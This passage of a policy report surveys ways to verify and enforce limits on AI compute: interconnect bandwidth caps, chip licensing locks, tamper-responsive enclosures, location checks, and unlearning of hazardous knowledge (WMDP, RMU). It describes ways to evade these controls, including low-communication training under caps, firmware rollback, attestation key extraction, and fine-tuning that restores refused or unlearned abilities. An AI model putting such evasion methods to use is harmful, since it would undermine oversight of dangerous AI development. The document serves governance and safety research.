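This comparison assumes ordinary training. In low-communication training, each pod works alone for many steps before exchanging results, and the developer compresses the data exchanged. Scher and Thiergart judged from published experiments that each technique could reduce average traffic about a hundredfold. The pods would then exchange about 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes (about 105 megabits) a second. They suggested one megabit a second as an illustrative limit that would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold.

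| Data passing in each direction | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Results exchanged in low-communication training | 13.1 megabytes |
| Illustrative limit (one megabit) | 125 kilobytes |
| Tokens during inference (incoming) | 85 kilobytes |

Developers can also divide training by placing different layers of one model in different pods and passing intermediate results between them. This requires sending much less data than exchanging gradients, but still at least 1,000 times as much as sending tokens. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the illustrative limit would let such a system process 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression and similar techniques improved that rate a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run, which processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

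The limit would inconvenience honest operators, because model weights also have to reach the chips over these connections. At 125 kilobytes a second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod's memory would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting operators use the high-speed setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, but they leave the details to later work.

A verifier would want assurance about what passes through the link during these periods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator could first send the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, where someone could check them before they went on to the pod. They also point out that loading a model, unlike training, moves data in only one direction. Both ideas are sensible, but the first requires both parties to trust a computer that handles the company's most valuable file.

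### The 2026 prototypes

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin described a two-server prototype that used four A100 chips and an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server recorded the traffic and sent the figures to a database, which raised an alert if they passed a threshold.

The two researchers trained two small language models across the servers: Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mixtral that uses only some of its weights for each token. Traffic between the servers averaged two to three gigabytes a second in these runs. They also ran finished models that generated text, images and short videos. Once the models were loaded, traffic for all three stayed below one megabyte a second, the threshold that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for their equipment. That threshold is eight times the one megabit a second in Scher and Thiergart's example.

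They then tested DiLoCo, a low-communication training method published in 2023. The two servers trained separately and exchanged results only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run easily, because each exchange produced a burst of roughly 150 to 200 megabytes a second, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second.

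Under a hard cap of one megabyte a second, the ordinary training run's 10 terabytes would take about 116 days to transfer, but the low-communication run's 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours. For a model this small, the cap would prevent ordinary training but only delay the low-communication version. A larger model would be delayed longer because it has more data to send at each exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried only a basic version of DiLoCo, and say they do not know whether someone could carry out a dangerous training run with much less traffic.

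The prototype's most serious weakness is that its monitor runs on the prover's own computers. The researchers think an average developer could hide a violation with little effort, and a state with even less. They offer the software as a way for companies to build confidence within a single country. A foreign government would need stronger evidence that the monitor covers every link and that nobody has altered its figures. Attestation from security hardware in the servers could supply some of this evidence, but the prototype did not include it.

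The experiment was also very different from a real data centre. Its models fitted on one or two chips, and data moved between the chips inside each server about 20 times more slowly than in a good production system. The monitor covered only the channels the researchers were using, and took a reading only every 15 seconds, which could leave gaps in its alerts. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, much of which is inference, or the many small experiments developers run before a main training run. Non-AI work such as weather simulation might also produce different traffic. The results support the basic claim that training and inference produce very different traffic, but provide little evidence of how well the limit would work against a capable opponent.

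According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a 2026 prototype from the engineering company Amodo Design uses separate hardware to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. The hardware consists of data processing units, which are programmable processors that handle network traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the work a success and further evidence that interconnect limits are practical.

A device that only caps traffic has a simpler task than a network tap, which records the traffic for a verifier. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that a data processing unit could fingerprint only about 162 gigabits of traffic a second, although its network link could carry 400. A cap in separate hardware is harder to falsify than a program on the prover's own server, as long as the prover cannot reprogram the hardware.

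### Training over slow connections

Many researchers are trying to reduce the traffic between chips that training requires. Some want to pool computers in different places over the internet. Others want to train one model across several distant data centres because no single site can get enough electricity. If they succeed, an interconnect limit that once prevented training may no longer do so.

Methods for training with less frequent communication have improved quickly. The original DiLoCo experiments used models as small as 150 million weights, which trained about as well with one exchange every 500 steps as with one after every step. In a later test of a model with 1.1 billion weights, performance was slightly worse with an exchange every 125 steps, and worse still with one every 500.

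By March 2026 a group had trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, over the internet. Rahman reports that it matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Covenant-72B's developers compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. Scher and Thiergart had assumed 100-fold compression, based partly on fine-tuning experiments, which now looks slightly cautious. But training Covenant-72B took only about an eightieth of the computation that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

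Decoupled DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in April 2026, allows training to continue when some of the hardware fails and lets a developer combine different types of chips in one run. This makes it easier to train on scattered, unreliable machines.

To estimate how large a training run such methods could support, Rahman built a simulator based on published experiments. He considered a developer with many small sites, each too small to require registration under the 2025 draft treaty, and allowed it about two years to train a model. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit. It would cost $31 million for 10²⁵, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶, a threshold in California law.

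These estimates assume an internet connection of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, which is very close to Scher and Thiergart's figure for low-communication training. Rahman finds that reaching 10²⁵ operations at that speed costs about three times as much as it would in a single cluster. That would deter a company that had other options, but probably not a state that badly wanted the model.

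The cost rises steeply on slower connections. For 10²⁵ operations, it goes from $31 million at 100 megabits a second to $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Even 10 megabits a second is slightly above Sarbakysh and Moskvin's threshold and ten times Scher and Thiergart's illustrative limit. The simulated sites are much smaller than a pod of 128 H100s, so the costs would differ for a cluster divided into such pods. Still, the figures suggest that a limit in this range would be a serious obstacle to anyone using the methods of early 2026.

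Rahman nevertheless advises against bandwidth caps on internet connections, because he thinks they would work poorly against states and place an extreme burden on everyone else. A developer with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at each site can afford a fast connection, and no government could audit every broadband customer. This is a good argument against relying on caps to stop training at undeclared sites, but a much weaker one against limiting bandwidth inside a declared data centre, where inspectors can see the equipment.

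He views the fixed set more favourably, since it would directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs, but points out that current chips do not have it. His recommendations include a registry of chips, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Hundreds of sites would need people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might report it. Interconnect limits depend on similar measures, because nobody can inspect the cables of a pod that its owner has not declared.

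The simulation's results for the largest runs are uncertain because Rahman fitted its main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of a model, then extended them to far larger systems. He also finds that much of the additional computation would be wasted, because copies that train separately drift apart and small sites cannot hold a model of the best size. He estimates that a distributed run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model no better than an efficient run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a single cluster. A developer could therefore exceed a legal threshold without obtaining the ability that the threshold was meant to represent.

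The future usefulness of interconnect limits depends on how much further training traffic can fall and how much inference traffic will rise. In the Llama example, low-communication training needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference. The margin looks smaller with newer figures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 need 1.4 megabytes a second, more than ten times the illustrative limit, because those chips can process far more tokens. If low-communication methods cut R1's training traffic by the same factor of 10,000, training would need about 13 megabytes a second, only nine times as much as inference.

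Compressing the tokens could restore much of this margin. The R1 estimate uses 16 bits per token, but Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit is probably enough. They think better training methods are unlikely to close the gap completely, though they expect the limits would have to change over time. O'Gara and colleagues warn that better methods could make large-scale training feasible even over deliberately limited links between pods. They expect such progress to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens operating licences or checks on a chip's location.

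AI systems might speed up this progress themselves. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers an agreement that begins when AI can already create new algorithms quickly. It finds no fundamental reason why bandwidth limits would have to slow research, though they might. Scher and Thiergart also worry that governments could use AI systems to find ways around interconnect limits. They suggest training the systems not to help violate international agreements, but estimate that developing this would take "1-100? years", so a limit that depended on it would not be much use in the near future.

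### Manufactured limits and switchable ones

If a government left the agreement, its technicians could easily undo Scher and Thiergart's limits on connections by changing the setting for each pod. A data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 780 pods of 128, so the work might take days or less if the high-speed equipment was still in place. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a change in a country's politics could end the arrangement, and cite the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

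The breakout time would be longer than those few days, because the government would still have to train the model. A large run takes weeks or months, during which a rival that had noticed the change could respond. Removing the high-speed equipment would add the time needed to buy and install it again, but operators could no longer load models quickly.

A fixed set should last longer, because the owner would have to defeat the protection built into the chips or obtain other chips. It is hard to say how much longer, since current hardware lacks the mechanism and no one has been able to try attacking it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take two to five years to produce chips with stronger security and deploy enough of them. They also doubt that any on-chip mechanism could withstand decades of open effort by a state, which might by then be making its own unrestricted chips.

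However, if nobody can loosen a limit, it may also be impossible to tighten. The American government's example from 2023 allowed one gigabyte a second between a fixed set of chips and the outside. About a year later, Scher and Thiergart estimated that low-communication training might need only 13.1 megabytes a second, about 76 times less. If a manufacturer had built chips to the 2023 example, many would probably still be running, with a limit far too loose to prevent this kind of training. With switchable equipment, the parties could have agreed on a lower rate and adjusted the network.

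O'Gara and colleagues describe a compromise they call an adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and exchange data only with chips whose identity it had checked. A regulator could raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect, or the total bandwidth between them, by sending a signed authorisation. The regulator could tighten the cap without replacing hardware, and the owner could not loosen it by moving a switch.

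The two sides of a treaty would have to agree on who can issue these authorisations. A rival would have little reason to trust the cap if the inspected government's own regulator issued them, and that government would be unlikely to let the rival control its chips alone. An attacker who could issue false authorisations might also raise the cap on many chips at once. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can make such remote changes secure against even a moderately well-funded attacker.

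## Locked firmware and operating licences

An adjustable cap requires a chip that can recognise a regulator's signed authorisation, and such a chip could also be designed to need an authorisation to work at all. Under this arrangement, called offline licensing, the chip counts its computation and stops when it reaches the amount its licence allows. The owner then has to get another licence from a regulator. O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions that a processor already contains. Intel can also rely on contracts and courts, but a lock that supports a treaty has to withstand an owner who wants to break it, and it depends on several security features working together.

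### From a key in the chip to a licence

All of these features use digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which makes signatures, and a linked public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not make them.

The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and keeps a list of the matching public keys. Nvidia permanently fuses such a key into each H100. A regulator can identify a chip by sending it a random number to sign. If nobody can copy the private key, the signature proves to anyone who trusts the manufacturer's list which chip replied. It does not show what software the chip is running.

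The manufacturer also signs each version of the firmware with its own private key. During secure start-up, the hardware checks this signature before the firmware runs. On the H100, a separate security component checks it before letting the main processor start. The check confirms that the firmware came from the manufacturer, but it alone cannot prove this to a regulator, who cannot see the result.

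Older firmware also has a valid signature, so if the manufacturer added licensing in a new version, owners could go back to the previous one, much as miners used Nvidia's own test driver to bypass its mining limiter. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase. The chip rejects any firmware whose version number is lower than the counter. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* warns that owners could still keep exploiting a single faulty release by never raising the counter past it.

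Attestation is the first step that gives an outsider evidence about the software. The chip uses its private key to sign data about itself, such as its firmware version and the value of the counter. A regulator can then confirm that a particular chip is running the licensing firmware and cannot return to an older version. The regulator still has to trust the manufacturer's word that the firmware does what it is supposed to.

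The licence carries proof in the other direction, from the regulator to the chip. It is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, the amount of work the chip may do, and a serial number. The chip checks the signature, that the identity number matches its own, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the serial number and counts the allowance down to zero. The chip doesn't need an internet connection for any of this, so the owner of an isolated data centre could request licences by email and load them by hand.

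The example in *Near-Term Enforcement* allows a chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a processor's steps. At roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100, the licence would last:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 560,000 seconds, or about six and a half days

Counting ticks is easy because the chip does not have to recognise what it is computing. This should make licensing simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter, but it also means that a licensed chip can run any computation.

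### Incapable only without permission

A lock makes a chip incapable only while it has no licence. An unlicensed chip cannot train a dangerous model or do anything else, but a licence gives it full power. By contrast, permission alone could not have restored the armour missing from the battleship *Hiei*.

Confidence in a lock depends partly on whoever holds the licensing key, who could approve a prohibited use or refuse a legitimate one. It also depends on the manufacturer. A dishonest employee, or a thief with the manufacturer's signing key, could produce firmware that ignores licences and that every chip would accept as genuine. Finally, it depends on how well the hardware withstands tampering by its owner, who can work on it in private for years.

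O'Gara and colleagues explain that chip designers have usually tried to protect a chip's users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. Nvidia, for example, built the H100's security features so that a cloud company's customers could safely share its machines. Ansari cites a RAND finding that these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

If a lock holds, it has an advantage that treaty conversions lacked. When Japan left its naval treaties, it could still use its ships while it rebuilt *Hiei*. A state that left an agreement backed by licences would lose the use of its chips, even for permitted work, once its licences ran out. It might stockpile licences before leaving, but a regulator could make this harder by refusing to issue more until each chip attests that it has used the earlier ones.

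A regulator could also issue new licences only after auditors have received evidence that the chips' recent work complied with the rules, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The licence would still not block a prohibited computation, but an owner who failed to account for one could not keep using the chips for long.

### Licensing through firmware alone

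The simplest design, which *Near-Term Enforcement* proposed in 2024, is a firmware update for chips that already have secure start-up, rollback protection and a small amount of memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all of these.

The design would mainly stop people from using stolen and smuggled chips. Stolen chips would soon run out of licences, and a smuggler would have to keep applying for new ones under false pretences. If inspectors found chips missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop licensing those chips without locating them.

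A chip's protected memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits for recording old licences. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would cover less than two years of weekly licences. The regulator could issue larger licences, but a smuggled chip would then keep working for longer. Alternatively, the chip could request new authorisation every time it starts. It would then not need to record old licences, but it would depend more on a prompt reply.

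The proposal's main acknowledged weakness is physical attack. Petrie and Aarne note that such attacks can make some devices accept firmware without a valid signature. *Near-Term Enforcement* argues that they may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles would give some protection against a smuggling ring but much less against a government, which could afford the equipment and would have many chips to practise on.

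Chips already in use are another problem, because their owners would have to install the update. The proposal would encourage them by making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These incentives should work on a large, lawful customer. A company that bought smuggled chips probably has no warranty to lose, so the update would do more to control future shipments than chips that have already been smuggled.

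### Thousands of small locks

A firmware lock can fail at a single point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip instead. Each block performs a minor but essential task, such as directing data left or right, and stops when its authorisation runs out. Anyone who wanted to use the chip without a licence would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

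A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator, and the regulator returns a licence that is valid only for that number, so old licences cannot be reused. The numbers are 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Even with a million chips, a thousand blocks on each and two licences per block per day for five years, the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is less than one in 10²⁵.

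The blocks would take up very little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. For 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

This is 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. In the main design, the blocks contain only the regulator's public key, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find no secret worth stealing. Petrie would also mix in blocks that work on different principles, including some that use no cryptography, in case someone finds a flaw in one design.

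Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough, because makers of bank cards and payment terminals have found that protecting cryptographic circuits from physical attack takes additional space. The blocks are also exposed, spread across the whole chip with no single hardened shell around them. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only about 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors. That would be a meaningful share of the chip, but probably not enough to rule out the design if a government required it.

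The licensing system outside the chip may be easier to attack than the blocks. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences and bypass the lock. If someone instead destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would stop for good. The key would also be in constant use. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would need a billion signatures for every round of licences, or about 11,600 a second if the round took a day. Computers can manage this, but the key would be harder to protect than one kept in a vault.

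Petrie's main goal is to stop a private group with a budget of about $1 billion from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A treaty would need stronger protection, but Petrie treats resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips only as a more ambitious target. To guard against flaws hidden during design or manufacture, Petrie would take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips.

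### A secure processor in a sealed enclosure

The third design could enforce narrower rules than turning a chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, called flexHEGs, which is a fuller version of the compliance processor in the 2024 *flex HEGs memo*. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips and the memory.

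A group of guarantee processors could combine their records and report, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. They could also enforce a rule, such as a maximum cluster size or a licence requirement for large training runs only. Under such a rule, an owner could run ordinary work without permission, which a licence that counts clock cycles does not allow. Each guarantee processor might also have to install a firmware update about every three months, and would block its AI chip if no update arrived.

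How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the owner wants to prove. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for claims about past work, since an inspector could later see that someone had opened it. A promise about future work requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects an intrusion and disables the chip before the intruder can get around the rules. Otherwise, a state that no longer cared about being caught could break the seal and keep using the chip. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an intrusion would erase the chip's secrets, including the key it uses to sign its reports, and could destroy microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip.

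Operators may not welcome hardware that can destroy itself. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms would be costly in a large cluster. If each enclosure had one false alarm per century, a data centre with 100,000 of them would lose about 1,000 chips a year, worth some $30 million at a typical H100 price. The enclosure would also have to release hundreds of watts of heat while keeping tools out, and technicians could not open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne aim for an additional cost of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, or up to 20 percent if senior decision-makers strongly support the scheme.

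The guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, as Ansari notes, although one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks. Petrie and colleagues admit that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. Even with better engineering, the processor can enforce a rule only where permitted and prohibited uses differ in the computation itself. If it observes a model searching for flaws in a computer system, for example, it cannot determine whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

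### How soon these locks could be ready

Published estimates differ greatly, mainly because some designs need new chips.

| Design | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Licensing through firmware | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 months for a sturdier version, and deployment within 12 months at best |
| Licensing with purpose-built hardware | 2 to 4 years to reach new chips |
| Embedded off-switches | No figure, but they need a new generation of chips |
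| FlexHEGs built into AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without them at the frontier |

Petrie and Aarne reach the last figure by adding two periods. They think manufacturers might need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had begun in April 2025, when the report was written, the changeover would end between late 2028 and early 2033. Yet Petrie and Aarne want flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction.

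They therefore also consider adding parts to existing machines, for example by replacing the card that connects a server to its network. An attacker could disconnect an added part more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so security would depend more on the enclosure. The earliest systems might rely on locks, seals and cameras.

Ansari's April 2026 review classifies embedded off-switches, flexHEGs and hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. The firmware design was two years old by then, although it was supposed to take one year. That estimate assumed that a manufacturer would do the work, so the delay does not show that it was wrong. Only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, so outside researchers cannot test the design on a real H100 without its help.

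### Attacks on chips already in use

Related security products have a poor record. Researchers have published a series of breaks of Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Ansari treats this history as a warning that such protection is hard to achieve in practice. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had extracted attestation keys from recent server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such keys can forge an attestation that makes an unprotected machine look protected. The finding also matters for Nvidia's chips, whose attestation normally relies partly on a secure server processor.

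The makers of these products generally do not promise to prevent sophisticated physical attacks. The breaks are therefore poor evidence about an enclosure designed mainly to resist physical attack. They are much better evidence against reusing today's features in a treaty and assuming that the owner will not open the device.

Having to repeat a physical attack on every chip may also be less of a barrier than it seems. O'Gara and colleagues cite news reports from November 2023 of assembly lines rebuilding gaming cards for AI data centres. Moving parts between circuit boards is far easier than altering circuits inside a chip, but the reports show that people will modify hardware in bulk if it is profitable. The instruments for finer work are also getting cheaper.

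### Checking where a chip is

American politicians have concentrated on the more limited aim of finding out whether exported chips have reached China. A server in a known place can help check this by sending the chip a random number and timing the reply, which the chip signs with the same private key it uses for attestation. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 750 kilometres of the server, too close to be in mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres away.

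Using several servers narrows the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network may have caused the delay. Regulators can get a more precise location by assuming typical internet speeds, but an owner with an unusually fast connection could mislead them. The method also fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key, because the reply would then show only where the copy is.

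A location check shows where a chip is, but not that it is incapable of prohibited uses. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia can still train a prohibited model, and its user may be in another country. The check becomes part of a built-in limit only if the chip stops working when it cannot confirm its location. This combination, called region locking, depends on everything that other locks depend on.

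### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from the bill becoming law to require that exported AI chips be covered by a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could use hardware, firmware or software, or consist of periodic visits to the buyer's premises. Because it would only have to detect diversion, it would not need to disable a smuggled chip.

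Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for "periodic" inspections by moving incriminating equipment beforehand. The wording neither rules out nor requires surprise visits. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so the law might result in anything from signed location checks to scheduled equipment counts.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not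 respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence, but an announcement by Nvidia less than three weeks later supports it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. It assesses location from data that the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, although the tool may still perform poorly against a customer who is trying to deceive it.

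Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. Chinese companies had ordered about 13 times that many H20s in early 2025 alone, so the tool probably covered only a small share of Nvidia's chips abroad. The new requirement applies to one class of customer, and a smuggler has no reason to install the software. The software could still expose a provider that bought chips lawfully and later passed them on, because those chips would stop reporting from the approved site.

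Nvidia said at the same time that it would apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that these rules concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. They address a gap in location checks, since a customer can use a chip remotely without moving it.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* hearing. Senators of both parties asked about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang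 meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements can be true, because export rules govern the sale, and until the tracking requirement Nvidia had few ways to follow a chip after it was sold.

On the same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach three bills. The main one would bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. In November Newsroom America had listed the Chip Security Act among three chip bills under consideration for the package,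 so it was probably one of those that Scott approved. The text of the defence bill was not yet available on 4 December.

### China's questions about back doors

Chip locks that reassure the American government may alarm Chinese buyers. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors, or hidden means of access or control, in its H20 chip. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors allowing remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that chips should have no off-switches because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

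Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contains a back door, but Nvidia could not easily prove that it does not, because a modern chip has tens of billions of transistors and its detailed design is secret. China therefore had to take the other side's account on trust, as Russia did with the launchers in Romania. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find security circuits and for inspectors to find malicious ones.

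Under offline licensing, a chip would stop by itself when it received no new licence. Nobody would have to reach it over a network, so it would not need a back door of the kind Nvidia denied. A foreign authority could still shut down a buyer's data centres by not issuing new licences. Ansari regards this concentration of power as the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of any technical problem.

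Petrie and colleagues would answer part of the concern by publishing the whole flexHEG design, letting experts from rival states take apart sample chips, and monitoring the factories that make the guarantee processors. They would also keep the circuit that destroys the chip separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. These measures would give a buyer far more evidence than a press statement, but they would also require Nvidia or another manufacturer to open up some of its most valuable designs and production lines.

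Sharing the licensing keys among several governments could reduce the danger that one of them misuses its power. Suppose there are *n* governments and a licence needs signatures from *k* of them. A thief must then steal *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 governments must refuse to block a licence. If there are five governments and all must sign, theft is very difficult, but any one of them can shut down everyone's chips. If three signatures are enough, no two governments can block a licence, but three may approve something that a rival considers dangerous. With only two governments, the choice is between giving each a veto and letting each license its own chips.

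Under a shared system, even a powerful state could not easily abandon the rules on chips it already owned. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to manufacture AI chips could still leave the system gradually by producing new chips without the lock.

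## Removing dangerous abilities from model weights

Locks on chips cannot contain a model whose weights are already public, so its developer has to remove dangerous abilities before releasing it. The developer can filter the training data, use unlearning, or concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of the model and delete that part. In experiments so far, intervening during training has worked better than unlearning afterwards, but nobody has published a test on the scale a state could afford.

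### Why a trained refusal is not enough

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals, but this leaves the unsafe knowledge in the weights, as O'Brien notes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested whether refusals survive tampering by applying five kinds of fine-tuning to a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that had learned to refuse. They then gave it harmful requests from a standard test, and on average 72.5 percent of the requests succeeded.

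A model that refuses dangerous requests is therefore much like the Aegis Ashore launcher, which Russia saw as a capable machine with different software. To claim that a model is incapable, a developer has to show that it lacks the dangerous knowledge, which requires a way to measure that knowledge.

### A test for hazardous knowledge

Most research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Specialists wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, at a cost of more than $200,000. A later version has 3,668 questions. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 25 percent.

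The questions cover knowledge close to hazardous information, such as the background needed to understand it, because a public test of the hazardous information itself would help attackers. The specialists also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable substitute.

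A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that does not know the background facts probably cannot help much with a weapon, while a model that knows them may still be unable to combine them into a workable plan. The test is also easier than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone and added a version without answer choices.

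### Unlearning by misdirection

Li and colleagues also proposed a way to lower the score. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state, which the later layers use. Their method fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states become useless when the text is hazardous and stay the same when it is not. Researchers now know the method as representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. In its usual form, it adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

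L = average over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the hidden state for token t at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and h₀(t) is the hidden state in the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the hidden states in that direction, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two hidden states. The first term is small when every hazardous passage produces the same meaningless hidden state. The second is small when ordinary text produces the same hidden states as in the original model. The number α sets the weight of the second term. An early version of the method pushed the hidden states away from those of an "expert" and towards those of a "novice", instead of in a random direction.

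In the first results, unlearning lowered the biosecurity score of Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, from 76.3 to 30.9 percent and its cybersecurity score from 45.8 to 29.2 percent. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 72.9 to 69.0 percent. An automated search for prompts that would extract a hazardous answer succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but had found none that worked on the unlearned model after 2,500.

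Li and colleagues had mainly closed models in mind, whose users cannot freely change the weights. When the weights are open, fine-tuning can restore most of the lost ability. Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3 8B and then fine-tuned it in up to 26 different ways, mostly for 500 steps. Unlearning had lowered the model's biosecurity score from 70.5 to 31.2 percent, but fine-tuning raised it to an average of 64.9 percent. One likely reason is that RMU changes very little of the model. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to adjust the weights in three layers, so most of what the model had learned probably remained.

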